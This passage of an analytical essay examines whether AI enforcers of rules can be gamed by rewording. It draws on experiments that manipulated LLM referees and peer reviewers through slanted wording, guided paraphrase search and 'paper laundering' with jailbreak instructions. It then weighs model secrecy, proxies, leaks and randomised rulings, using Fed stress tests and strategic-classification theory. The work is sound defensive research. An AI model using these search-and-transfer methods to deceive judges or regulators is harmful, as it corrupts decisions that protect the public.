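| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 2.7% | 19.5% | 8.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 1.0% | 9.7% | 4.0% |
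| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) | 0.7% | 17.3% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) | 0.9% | 9.4% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | 0.7% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 5.9% | 22.6% | 12.3% |

GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5, and GPT-5.5 was much better than either. Successive Claude models got slightly worse and then slightly better, while DeepSeek's newer model waived more than four times as many rolls as its predecessor. An authority that replaces its enforcer with a newer model from the same company can't assume the new one will do better. The two models in the test that specialize in step-by-step reasoning did no better than related models, but two are too few to support a firm conclusion.

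Accuracy on plain statements was a poor guide to accuracy on slanted ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Instruct made one mistake on 1,152 plainly worded actions that needed a roll, but 250 when the players added spurious reasoning to the same actions. A regulator that tested only plain wordings would have missed this weakness.

Along with the player's statement, each referee received a separate account of the true situation, which an enforcer would lack, and an instruction to treat that account as objective reality. The models that failed did so despite having the correct facts. Access to that account may explain why playing down the risk was the least effective of the three slants, at 6.8%, since the referee could find there whatever the player had left out. An enforcer that reads only the applicant's account could not do this, so omission could well be more effective.

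The AI writers in this experiment produced each wording once, without seeing any rulings, so nobody searched for statements that would win. A player who tried all four wordings on a copy of GPT-5.4 and used one that worked would avoid at least 43% of the required rolls, which is the share avoided with spurious reasoning alone, compared with 8% for a player who simply stated the action.

Some of the slanted statements don't keep to the facts. A claim of expertise adds a fact that may be untrue, and some statements that play down the risk also assert that the action succeeds. The results therefore cover both rewording and descriptions that would be false or selective in a regulatory filing. They also depend heavily on which model wrote the tests. The models failed on 17% of the material written by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 2% of the material written by GPT-5.4, partly because Gemini's situations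 were harder to judge even in plain wording. The 9% average would have been quite different with other writers.

A smaller experiment by Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues (2026), *CriticaLLM*, supports this. They built an automated referee for a simplified version of Dungeons & Dragons, with a separate AI judge that checks whether each action is legal, and tested the judge against 11 styles of persuasion, including begging, flattery and claims that everyone does it. Nine experienced players also tried the whole system, and all had actions rejected. Most thought the rejections legitimate, but six thought the checks easy or fairly easy to get around. The four models used were small or old even then, so the results are better evidence of how readily players look for a way around an AI judge than of how good such judges can be.

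### Searching for a better review

Scientific peer review is the closest analogue to offline search. Some conferences now use AI to produce reviews, and many human reviewers use it without saying so. An author can privately run a similar model on different versions of a paper and submit the one it rates highest. Kaneko (2026) automated that process in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* and compared it with random paraphrasing.

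Kaneko collected 128 unaccepted papers for each of five AI conferences, and kept only those that an AI reviewer had given less than half the maximum score. The search for higher-scoring wording changed only the abstract. In each of 32 rounds, a rewriting model produced eight paraphrases, and the reviewer model scored each one eight times. The rewriting model then used the drafts and their average scores to generate new paraphrases aimed at higher scores in the next round. Software discarded drafts that strayed too far from the original meaning or read unnaturally. The search took 2,048 queries per paper.

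The papers written for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had an average score of 4.2 out of 10 before rewording. Guided search raised it to between 5.2 and 6.4, depending on which model did the rewriting. Producing the same number of paraphrases without feedback raised it to 4.6. The two open models that Kaneko tried as rewriters were the weakest and didn't always beat the unguided paraphrases by a statistically significant margin.

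The difference is larger than the merit-and-error model predicts. In that model, the best of 256 independent drafts should have an error about 2.8 standard deviations above the average. If the unguided paraphrases gained their 0.4 points in this way, one standard deviation is about 0.14 points. GPT-4o's smaller gain as a rewriter, 1.4 points, would then be about ten standard deviations, which no feasible number of unguided paraphrases could reach. The feedback evidently led the search to wordings that an ordinary paraphraser would almost never produce. An authority that tests its enforcer on a few hundred random rewordings of each plan could therefore miss a winning description that a guided search would find.

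Kaneko also tested the papers on models other than the one that had guided the search. Across the five conferences, the original papers' scores averaged 2.7. After the search, they averaged between 4.2 and 4.5 from the model that had guided it and between 3.2 and 3.8 from other models. With other models, the papers kept 61% of the gain when the search had used Claude Sonnet 4, 53% with GPT-4o, and 31% with Gemini 2.5. These percentages are rough because the conferences use different scales. They also measure average gain rather than a transfer rate, which counts how many of the versions that succeed with one model also succeed with another. But they suggest that a search finds some weaknesses peculiar to one model and others that several models share.

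Three doctoral students compared 64 of the abstracts with the originals, giving 2 points if the meaning was exactly the same and 0 if it was completely different. The guided paraphrases averaged between 1.7 and 1.8, about the same as the unguided ones. An existing attack method that puts no limit on changes in meaning scored 0.5 to 0.7. The gains from Kaneko's search therefore came mostly from rewording, though a score of 1.7 leaves room for small shifts in meaning. Such a shift may be harmless in an abstract, but how a rule applies can depend on the difference between "will" and "may".

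Human ICLR reviewers had scored the original papers. The AI reviewers' scores were slightly lower than theirs before the search and roughly one to two points higher after it. This is good evidence that the search moved the AI reviewers away from human judgment of the same research, but no human reviewer scored the rewritten versions, and some people might have liked them better too.

### Faithful rewriting and overclaiming

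Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, tested three ways of revising an abstract on 80 rejected conference papers, half written by humans and half by AI. GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash acted as reviewers. The strictest method preserved the abstract's meaning exactly. In the second, which they call "rewriting", they wrote a new abstract from a summary of the whole paper, which could include different facts but had to stay faithful to the research. The third exaggerated the paper's contribution. Most searches produced only 20 drafts.

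The search succeeded for about 38% of papers, counting the best of the three strategies for each. Success meant that the average of eight reviews rose and the rise passed a statistical test. Among these papers, the rating increased by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini and 0.88 with GPT. According to Li and colleagues, the search took about five minutes and cost about $1 per paper.

The true effect is probably somewhat smaller than 38%, though still substantial. Each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, so with three strategies per paper, luck alone could produce apparent successes for up to about 14% of papers. The 38% also includes the exaggerated abstracts, so it is not the success rate of honest rewording.

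Faithful rewriting, however, had the highest success rate of the three strategies with both reviewers, and the largest average gain. The plating firm's equivalent would be a truthful account that selects and arranges the facts with the enforcer in mind. Such an account is harder to punish than a lie, and if exaggeration doesn't work better, the firm has no reason to risk lying.

Li and colleagues did not have people check that the faithful versions were faithful. They relied on the rewriting model's instructions and, for the strictest strategy, on the model's judgment of whether two texts meant the same. A rewritten abstract could also score higher because it is clearer than the original, but two measurements count against that explanation. The reviewers' scores for soundness and contribution rose more than their scores for presentation, although the experiments had not changed. The rewritten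 abstracts were also slightly less fluent by a standard statistical measure.

The effect was weaker on 20 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*. Faithful rewriting succeeded for four of them with Gemini and one with GPT. The test would produce one success in 20 by chance. These papers were about twice as long, so the abstract made up 1.5% of the text instead of 3.5%. The journal had also accepted them, so they may have had less room to improve.

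Success rates generally fell when Li and colleagues evaluated the rewritten abstracts with different review instructions or a different model, including the larger GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the papers that did succeed, the gain in rating was about as large as before. For one paper on which the ordinary search had failed to produce a significant gain, using about 17 times as much computing increased the gain from half a point to one and a half points. One paper doesn't establish a trend, but this result shows that a successful rewording can exist even when a smaller search fails to find it.

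An author may be able to raise an AI reviewer's score with a single rewrite, without any search. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave a model the full text of a paper and an AI review of it, then asked for one rewrite. They call this "paper laundering". They tried 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and reviewer models on 60 papers submitted to ICLR in 2026. The rewrites raised the average score by 0.45 points out of 10 and cost about 25 cents per paper.

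Of the three peer-review experiments, this one isolates the effect of wording least well. Most of the edits were stylistic, but some added interpretations that the paper's results didn't support, and one of the four sets of instructions told the model to try to jailbreak the reviewer. Baumann and colleagues reasonably argue that such additions make the papers worse, but part of the gain may therefore come from false statements. The table compares the three designs.

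| | Kaneko | Li and colleagues | Baumann and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the model could change | Abstract | Abstract | Whole paper |
| Drafts per paper | 256 | Usually 20 per strategy | 1 |
| Feedback | Scores of the previous round's drafts | Each round starts from the best draft so far | One AI review |
| Did the facts stay the same? | Nearly, according to three human readers | Two strategies were meant to keep them; one exaggerated | Not always |
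| Effort per paper | 2,048 queries | About $1 | About $0.25 |

### From review scores to rulings

A higher score helps a party before an enforcer only if it changes the decision. On ICLR's scale, 3 means "reject", 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it. When Li and colleagues looked only at papers that the AI had clearly rejected, scores for more than half improved significantly, by an average of at least 1.25 points, but a paper that rises from 3 to 4.25 is still rejected. Some individual reviews rose from 3 to 6, but the success rate counts improved scores, not reversed decisions.

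AI reviewers also have more discretion than an enforcer should have, because they must judge a paper's importance and originality without a rulebook that settles either. Wording could influence a decision much less under a rule that limits copper to a fixed concentration than under a standard such as "likely to cause significant harm." CoC-Seduce shows that wording can still sway a model when the rule is fairly clear and the facts are known, though it rarely swayed the best models.

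In another respect, the peer-review results probably understate the danger. An AI reviewer could check a misleading abstract against the other 96% of the paper, which the search hadn't changed, but the plating firm writes everything the enforcer reads. If changing 3.5% of a document can change a verdict, controlling the whole document may have a larger effect, unless the authority requires supporting evidence that the firm can't reword.

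The models tested are also an uncertain guide to how an actual enforcer would rule. Kaneko's three reviewers date from 2024 and 2025, and Li and colleagues mainly used small, cheap models with little reasoning. An authority would presumably use one of the stronger models now available for rulings with legal force. Earlier research reviewed by Suttle and Lillis found that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade. In CoC-Seduce, however, some newer models were easier to sway than the ones they replaced, so whoever adopts an enforcer would have to test that particular model.

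The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a human comparison. If wording also sways officials, an AI enforcer that responds to it may be no worse than the people it replaces. Human reviewers are inconsistent, and Baumann and colleagues cite a NeurIPS conference experiment in which about half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from another group of reviewers. But they point out that human errors are spread across many people, so a trick that works on one reviewer may not work on the next. AI reviewers are more alike, and their scores correlated much more closely with each other (0.49) than with human scores (0.15).

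No experiment has yet tested a rule that has a right answer by using a guided search for rewordings that stay true. CoC-Seduce has such a rule but no search, and the peer-review studies apply a search to judgments that have no right answer. An authority could run the missing experiment before it adopted an enforcer. It would collect plans that everyone agrees the rule forbids, have a program search for rewordings that a copy of the enforcer clears, and have people discard any that changed the facts. It would then show the remaining versions to both the enforcer and experienced officials. If the officials refused plans that the enforcer cleared, the search would have found weaknesses in the enforcer and not just better ways to describe the plans.

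## Keeping the enforcer secret

Searching for a description that will pass is less reliable on a proxy than on a copy of the enforcer, so an authority's obvious defence is to keep the enforcer secret. The Federal Reserve did this for years with the models behind its bank stress tests, then published them in full in October 2025.

### The rule, the model and the answers

An authority can keep secret the rule, the model that applies it, or the model's answers. Here "the model" includes the instructions and the weights, and "the answers" include any scores and reasons that come with a ruling.

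| Kept secret | What a searcher loses | What a party with a lawful plan loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rule | The text it would give to a proxy | The ability to plan to comply |
| The model | A copy, with its exact, private and nearly free answers | Certainty about borderline plans |
| The answers | Material for training a proxy or checking one | Precedents, and evidence that the authority treats similar plans alike |

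A secret rule hurts honest parties most. If the plating firm doesn't know that the rule is about harm to the river, it has no reason to take the copper out.

The authority can't hide its answers completely, because it has to tell each applicant whether the plan passed. It can withhold its reasons, the model's probabilities, and its rulings on other parties' plans. Hiding only the model gives less protection than it seems to, because a firm can train an imitation on the published answers, as Papernot and colleagues did with image classifiers.

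### The Federal Reserve's models

Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, projects how the largest banks would fare in a hypothetical severe recession lasting nine quarters. Twenty-one component models use the scenario and the bank's data to project revenues, losses and capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses). Since 2020 the projected fall in a bank's capital ratio has helped determine how much capital it must hold. A bank gains if the models underestimate its risks, much as the plating firm gains if the enforcer underestimates the harm from copper.

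The rule behind the Federal Reserve's bank stress test was public, and the Fed released the scenario by mid-February and each bank's results in June. From 2019 it also published some equations and showed how its models treated hypothetical loan portfolios, but a bank still couldn't run the test itself.

Daniel Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, defended this secrecy in a September 2016 speech. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) quotes him as saying, "Full disclosure would permit firms to game the system." He expected banks that knew the model to fit their portfolios to its parameters and take risks where the test measured them poorly, much as arrangers had done with the rating agencies' software.

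The banks complained that even if they prepared as well as they could, they might still face an unexpected and costly failure. Leitner and Williams take this complaint seriously, partly because of evidence that banks cut mortgage lending when they were unsure how regulators would treat certain mortgages.

On December 23, 2024, the Federal Reserve announced that it would propose disclosing its stress-test models and inviting comment on them. The next day, banks and business groups announced a lawsuit against the stress tests. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, later said she was disappointed that it had taken a lawsuit to make the board act (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). She also criticized the tests for large swings from year to year and for lacking a meaningful appeals process.

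### Publication and Barr's dissent

The Federal Reserve's board approved the proposal by six votes to one in October 2025. American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* reports that the Fed released the equations, variables and coefficients before the vote, so the public could comment on whether publication was wise only after it had happened.

The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) gives several reasons for disclosure: outsiders can find mistakes in the models, banks can plan their capital better, investors can judge banks' risks, and the public has more reason to trust the results. Waller, in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), also expects disclosure to build confidence in the fairness of the process. Bowman made the more basic argument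 that regulated firms should face "clearly articulated and transparent rules" (quoted in Reg Report's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment, citing need for transparency*, 2025).

The proposal also concedes Tarullo's point that disclosure could help banks arrange their assets to minimize their capital requirements, and risks could then build up where the models are weakest. If every bank relied on the same published model, they might all move into the same assets whose risk it underestimates.

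Governor Michael Barr cast the dissenting vote. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicts that banks will move into assets whose risks the models underestimate and make their balance sheets look safer around the test date. They may also buy temporary hedges that reduce losses in the test but couldn't be maintained in a real crisis. He also expects the comments to push requirements only downward, since banks will object to any part of a model that raises their requirements and stay quiet about the parts that are too lenient.

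Barr calculates that changes to three groups of models would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. That figure measures the effect of the new models, not of disclosure. He complains that the proposal doesn't try to estimate how much gaming, the main risk of publishing the models, would lower capital, but neither he nor anyone else on the board gives an estimate.

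Banks had found ways to game the stress tests before the Federal Reserve published its models, so secrecy at best limited this behaviour. The Federal Reserve's own analysis cites a 2019 article, "How banks game stress tests", from a time when the models were still largely secret.

The Federal Reserve proposed some safeguards. It would test banks' balance sheets as of September 30 instead of December 31. The earlier date falls before it publishes the scenario for comment, so banks couldn't rearrange their assets in response. It would also choose the date for testing trading positions from a full year instead of five months. An AI enforcer that rules on planned conduct can't rely on an earlier record in the same way, because none exists and the party writes its description after studying the model.

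### How publication slows a model down

The models become harder to change once banks can comment on them. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) explains that under the proposal, a change would need public comment if it moved any bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average by 0.1. The Federal Reserve would have to respond to the comments before using the new version.

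The effect appeared within months. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) kept banks' existing capital buffers in place until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, dissented again. He said he had opposed the comment process because it would make the tests stagnate, and that this was already happening.

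A slow-changing model is nearly as useful as a public one to a party searching for a description that will pass. An authority that keeps its model secret can fix a weakness quietly, whereas publishing the model and holding a long comment process can leave a known weakness in place for a year.

In 2001, the regulator of the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac set out its stress test model in a regulation. Frame and colleagues, whose 2015 paper the Federal Reserve cites, found that the regulator left the model's estimates unchanged until the government took over both companies in 2008, and that the model greatly underestimated their losses. They blame outdated estimates and a mild scenario, so the case is evidence about the risk of not updating a model, not about gaming.

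The industry mostly welcomed publication. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit said that anyone would now be able to review the models. Several trade groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, sent a joint comment letter, which SIFMA (2026) published.

The Federal Reserve (2026) finalized the changes on September 30, 2026. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the vote was again six to one and that the board will seek comment on scenarios and models every year. The board will also average each bank's results over two years. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reports that averaging begins in 2028 and that Barr again dissented (鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). On December 3, the bank groups told an Ohio federal court that they were dropping their suit (Hill, 2026, in *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

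It is too early to tell whether Barr and Tarullo were right, because the Federal Reserve has not yet set any bank's capital buffer with the publicly reviewed models. Even a clear result would be better evidence about changing a plan than about rewording one. Banks game the test by buying and selling real assets, which costs money, and they report their holdings under detailed rules.

### When secrecy beats disclosure

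Leitner and Williams analyse the dispute with a simple model in which a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only a noisy estimate. The bank always prefers the risky asset, because other people bear part of the cost if it fails in a crisis. The risky asset is better for society only if its crisis value is high enough.

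A bank with the safe asset always passes the test. A bank with the risky asset passes if the regulator's estimate is above a threshold. If it fails, it has to switch to the safe asset and also suffers a cost, such as a fall in its share price. A bank that doesn't know the estimate therefore takes the risky asset only if

P(pass) × gain from the asset > P(fail) × cost of failing.

Suppose 100 banks can each buy a good risky asset and another 100 can each buy a bad one. A bank gains $6 million from holding either kind. The regulator's estimates are as follows.

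| | Strong estimate | Borderline estimate | Weak estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good assets | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Bad assets | 10 | 20 | 70 |

A hard test passes only strong estimates, while an easy one also passes borderline estimates. Suppose failing costs a bank $10 million.

If the regulator discloses its estimates and uses the easy test, banks buy 90 good assets and 30 bad ones. The banks that buy the 30 bad assets are gaming the test, since they know the assets are bad and the regulator overrates them. If the regulator keeps its estimates secret, a bank with a bad asset faces a 30% chance of gaining $6 million and a 70% chance of losing $10 million, so it chooses the safe asset. Banks with good assets still go ahead, and 90 of them pass.

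If the test is hard, keeping it secret stops anyone from buying the good assets, which is roughly what the banks complained about. A good asset now has only an even chance of passing, and since the buyer gains $6 million if it passes and loses $10 million if it fails, buying one loses $2 million on average. The regulator can fix this by making the test easier and keeping it secret. Leitner and Williams prove that a regulator free to set the threshold does better with complete secrecy than with complete disclosure.

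Now suppose that failing costs only $2 million. Under the secret easy test, a bank with a bad asset expects to gain $1.8 million from passing and lose $1.4 million from failing, so secrecy no longer deters it. The hard test would deter it, but would also stop half of the good assets.

The regulator can do better here by telling each bank only whether its estimate is strong. All 60 banks with strong estimates buy, including 10 with bad assets. A bank with a bad asset and no strong estimate now has only a two-in-nine chance of passing, which isn't worth the risk. A bank with a good asset and no strong estimate still has a four-in-five chance, so it buys.

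| Cost of failing | Test | Disclosure | Good assets held | Bad assets held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | Hard | Secret | 0 | 0 |
| $10 million | Easy | Full | 90 | 30 |
| $10 million | Easy | Secret | 90 | 0 |
| $2 million | Easy | Full or secret | 90 | 30 |
| $2 million | Hard | Secret | 50 | 0 |
| $2 million | Easy | Partial | 90 | 10 |

The case for secrecy weakens if the regulator must use the same threshold for very different banks. Leitner and Williams show that full disclosure can then be better, because a test easy enough to reassure a cautious bank doesn't deter a bold one. This exception could be very important for an AI enforcer, which would usually apply one standard to everyone, from a family workshop to a multinational. Partial disclosure also requires a regulator that keeps to its announced policy, which may be difficult when a large bank asks for more information.

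In Leitner and Williams's model, secrecy works because banks are afraid of failing. If a refusal costs the plating firm only a small filing fee, the firm will file its forbidden plan and hope it's approved. But secrecy would still help protect the river, because the firm can change how the enforcer reads its plan by rewording it, and without a copy of the enforcer it doesn't know which wording to choose. Secrecy doesn't have this benefit in the model, where each bank gets a single estimate that it can't alter.

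### What honest parties lose by guessing

Strategic classification offers a different argument against secrecy. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study applicants who don't know a classifier and have to infer it from examples of its past decisions. They define the *price of opacity* as

error rate when applicants must guess the classifier − error rate when they know it.

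This price can be positive even though ignorance makes gaming harder. A classifier built to resist gaming sets a stricter standard because applicants are expected to present themselves well. A qualified applicant who doesn't know about the stricter standard may fall just short of it.

Ghalme and colleagues show that secrecy must reduce a classifier's accuracy if it changes the outcomes of more than twice as many applicants as the classifier would otherwise get wrong. Suppose the classifier classifies 5% of applicants wrongly when they know how it works, and secrecy changes the outcome for 15%. At best, the changes correct all of the original mistakes. The other 10% of applicants then go from the right outcome to the wrong one, so the error rate rises from 5% to at least 10%.

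The result is a useful warning to an authority that raises its threshold because it expects everyone to polish their descriptions, but then hides the model, so honest firms don't know what polish it expects. But the result assumes that the authority would use the same classifier whether it was secret or public. An authority that planned on secrecy could choose a more lenient one, as in Leitner and Williams's model. Secrecy is also likely to help the authority if most of the people who benefit from knowing the classifier have forbidden plans.

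*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) examines partial disclosure. Applicants start with beliefs about which classifier the decision maker might be using, and the decision maker can truthfully rule out some of the possible classifiers. Revealing some information makes manipulation easier, but it can still improve accuracy if it helps qualified applicants get accepted while unqualified applicants would still have to change too much.

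An authority could apply the same idea by publishing guidance that is more useful to lawful parties than to others. In the river example, it could announce that the enforcer refuses any description that omits the river's flow for the month of the discharge. A firm with a harmless plan would avoid a pointless refusal. The firm with the copper would learn that it has to mention the low water in August, which doesn't help it much.

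### Does disclosure really enable gaming?

Cofone and Strandburg are sceptical when officials and companies defend secrecy by saying that people would game the algorithm. They argue that people can do this only in a narrow range of situations, even if they know exactly how the algorithm works. A person has to be able to change what the algorithm measures, and this has to be easier than changing what it is meant to measure. Someone who knows that a lender looks at ten years of payments still can't go back and pay an old bill on time.

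This argument is persuasive for many credit scores but much weaker for an AI enforcer. Rewording a description is far easier than changing the plan, so the test that Cofone and Strandburg use to reject many arguments for secrecy would support keeping the enforcer's model secret. It would not support hiding the rule, since a firm that changes its plan to satisfy the rule isn't gaming it.

Bambauer and Zarsky treat secrecy as one of several ways to resist gaming. A decision maker can also change its algorithm often, make it more complicated, or rely on traits that people can't easily change. Frequent changes would defeat the purpose of a fixed enforcer, and it would be unfair to judge a discharge by the firm's traits instead of by what the firm plans to put in the river. An authority committed to a fixed enforcer that reads descriptions therefore has fewer alternatives to secrecy than most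 decision makers.

### Secret audits and public rules

American tax law already lets the IRS keep secret the statistical formulas it uses to score tax returns and help decide which ones to examine. Since 1981, section 6103 of the tax code has exempted the IRS from any legal requirement to disclose its standards for selecting returns, or the data behind them, if the Treasury determines that disclosure would "seriously impair" tax enforcement. A taxpayer who knew the formulas could keep each deduction just below the level that attracts attention.

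The secrecy is easier to defend because the formula doesn't determine what anyone owes. A taxpayer who escapes an audit still owes the tax, and one who is audited can dispute the result under published law, first with the examiner and then in court. An AI enforcer's clearance, however, would determine whether the plating firm may discharge its rinse water. Section 6103 is therefore a good precedent for hiding how an authority chooses which clearances to check, but a weaker one for hiding how it grants them.

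In *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984), the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen made a broader case for keeping some legal standards from the public. Conduct rules govern how the public behaves, and decision rules govern how officials judge that behavior. Dan-Cohen imagines the public and the officials in separate soundproof rooms, so that each group hears only the rules addressed to it. Lawmakers could then tell the public that threats never excuse a crime, giving people the strongest reason to resist, while telling judges to excuse anyone who gave in to a threat that few people could have withstood. If the public heard about the excuse, some people would give in too easily or pretend they had been threatened.

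In these terms, the river rule is a conduct rule, and the enforcer's weights and instructions are its decision rules. Like the judge's leniency, the enforcer's mistakes do the least harm if nobody counts on them. But Dan-Cohen's judges excuse people on purpose, for good reasons, whereas nobody chose the 2% of wordings that win. Separating the two kinds of rules also requires keeping the decision rules from the public, and a party with a copy of the enforcer has full access to them.

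### The objection that people must be able to know the law

Lon Fuller's *The Morality of Law* (1964) tells the story of King Rex, who writes a legal code and announces that it will remain a state secret. His subjects are unhappy because they can't obey rules they can't read. Fuller concludes that a system that completely fails to make its rules known doesn't count as a legal system at all, even a bad one.

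If the enforcer has the final say, publishing the river rule does less to justify hiding the software than an authority might claim. Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in *The Path of the Law* (1897) that lawyers use "law" to mean a prediction of what the courts will do. On that view, a firm that knows the words "likely to cause significant harm" but can't predict how the enforcer will apply them doesn't yet know the law. Human judges are hard to predict too, but they usually give reasons, and another court can review their decisions.

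A dispute in Houston shows how American courts may respond. The school district used a private company's secret algorithm to score teachers and could dismiss those who scored badly. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due-process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The judge suggested that the proper remedy was for the district to stop relying on the algorithm, and didn't order the company to reveal its trade secrets. The parties later settled.

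The objection is strongest for people whom the enforcer wrongly refuses, because they need to find out why it refused and show that it was wrong. The plating firm has no comparable claim to learn where the enforcer mistakenly clears forbidden plans, because those clearances aren't part of the law in any sense Fuller would recognize. However, the same weights produce both kinds of mistake, so an authority can't publish the wrongful refusals while hiding the mistaken clearances.

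A reasonable compromise would be to keep the weights secret but publish the rule, guidance on what a description must contain, and the reasons for each refusal. An applicant could then take a refusal to a person who reads the rule afresh. If nobody can overrule the enforcer, the compromise fails, and the case for publishing the model becomes much stronger. A drawback of the compromise is that publishing reasons would make guided search easier.

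Complete secrecy would also hide the enforcer's mistakes from people who want to fix them. Nobody outside the authority could run a guided search for false clearances and report the results. The authority could give copies to selected auditors under a duty of confidentiality, though each copy makes a leak more likely.

### Proxies and leaks

Even perfect secrecy would leave the plating firm with a proxy. In the earlier example, relying on a proxy with 40% transfer cut the firm's chance of a clearance from 98% to 39%. That is a large improvement for the authority, but 39% is still far above the 2% for an untested description. Kaneko's experiments with other reviewer models suggest that imitations can be useful without being accurate.

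The benefit of secrecy shrinks further if the firm may file again after a refusal. Suppose the firm finds three very different descriptions that pass the proxy, and each independently has a 40% chance of passing the real enforcer. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Secrecy therefore works much better if the authority also limits repeated filings.

Leaks are a greater threat to a fixed enforcer than to an ordinary model, because the enforcer has to stay secret for as long as it is in use. If the chance of a leak is 5% a year, the chance of at least one is 40% over ten years and 79% over thirty. The authority may not notice a leak when it happens. Barr objected that the Federal Reserve can't "un-disclose" its models until they change materially, and the same applies to stolen weights. The authority can restore secrecy only by replacing the enforcer, which is what people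 who want a fixed one are trying to avoid.

Access to a leak or a good proxy would also be unequal. A large company with hundreds of past rulings on its own plants, a former official on its staff and money for training might build a proxy with 60% transfer. A family workshop that asks a commercial chatbot might get 10%. If both have forbidden plans, the company's chance of a clearance is about six times the workshop's. If both have lawful plans, the workshop is more likely to file a wording that the enforcer would wrongly refuse, because the company can spot the problem before filing.

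Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2022) study a related inequality in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*. People who don't know a decision rule try to infer it from friends and acquaintances who have already applied, so different groups end up with different information. A rule that maximizes total welfare can then leave some groups less qualified than they were before, because they put their effort into the wrong things. A small firm that misjudges what the enforcer requires could likewise spend its money on a filter that does little for the river.

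Publishing the model would remove most of this inequality, but it would also give every firm a copy. Whether publishing is worse than secrecy depends on how many firms already have good proxies. If only a few do, secrecy prevents many false clearances, though it is somewhat unfair, but if most large polluters do, it mainly disadvantages small firms and outside critics.

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the principle that a cryptographic system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A stolen key is easier to replace than a whole system. An AI enforcer has no key, so an authority that follows the principle would have to add one, such as a new secret random draw for each filing.

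## Making rulings random

A new random draw for each filing would stop a party with a copy of the enforcer from knowing in advance how the real one will rule. The party could run its copy a thousand times, but it would learn only the odds of each ruling. An authority could make the draw at four different points.

| Design | What the authority draws at random | What a party with copies can still work out |
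| --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy rulings | The ruling, with odds that depend on the description | Which description has the best odds |
| Random choice of enforcer | Which of several enforcers rules | Which description the most enforcers would clear |
| Random rewriting | A new wording, which the enforcer reads instead of the original | Which description survives the most rewritings |
| Random review | Which filings an official also examines | How likely a review is |

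The first three designs become much less effective if the party can file again and get a new draw. Suppose the best description the plating firm can find is cleared 10% of the time. If the firm may file only once, the random draw has reduced its chance of clearance from 100% to 10%. If it may file the same text 20 times, its chance of at least one clearance is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. From here on, we assume that the firm may file only once.

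### Noise in each ruling

Two enforcers can both falsely clear 2% of rewordings but differ in how much a firm gains by searching for one that clears. Suppose one enforcer always clears the same 2% of wordings, while the other clears every wording 2% of the time. A firm with a copy of the first can find a wording that is certain to clear after about 50 tries. If it faces the second, no amount of searching raises its chance above 2% when it files. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction for AI judges in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* and show that common measures of a judge's stability do not distinguish between the two cases.

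A model's *temperature* controls how much chance enters its choice of words, and operators who want repeatable answers often set it to zero. Feng and colleagues had the model Qwen3.6-27B compare pairs of answers under 48 equivalent versions of its instructions. Two identical calls disagreed about 35% of the time at temperature 1 and less than 1% of the time at temperature 0. But at temperature 0, the verdicts depended nearly five times as much on how the instructions were worded.

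The reason is fairly simple. Suppose the model leans slightly towards "allowed" under one wording and equally slightly towards "forbidden" under another. If the strength of the lean is *a* and the temperature is *T*, the chance of "allowed" is

1 / (1 + e^(−a/T)).

Lowering the temperature turns small leans into near-certainties. Leans of +1 and −1 give chances of 73% and 27% at temperature 1, but 99% and 1% at temperature 0.2. Feng and colleagues varied the judge's instructions, not the text it judged, so we can only infer that descriptions would behave the same way. If they do, an authority that makes its enforcer repeatable also lets the searcher find texts that win every time.

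Adding noise back to the rulings has serious drawbacks. Suppose the authority in the merit-and-error model adds fresh random noise to every score, as large as the error from wording. The firm has the weights, so it can switch the noise off while it tests descriptions.

| Chance of clearance | Without noise | With noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lawful plan, untested wording | 90% | 82% |
| Forbidden plan, untested wording | 2% | 7% |
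| Forbidden plan, best of 200 wordings | 98% | 74% |

Adding randomness to the rulings hurts honest parties and more than triples the chance of a favorable ruling for a violator who never tested different wordings. For a firm that tested 200 wordings before filing, the chance falls by about a quarter, to 74%. The firm can recover most of that loss by testing 5,000 wordings, which raises its chance to about 94%.

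### When random classification pays

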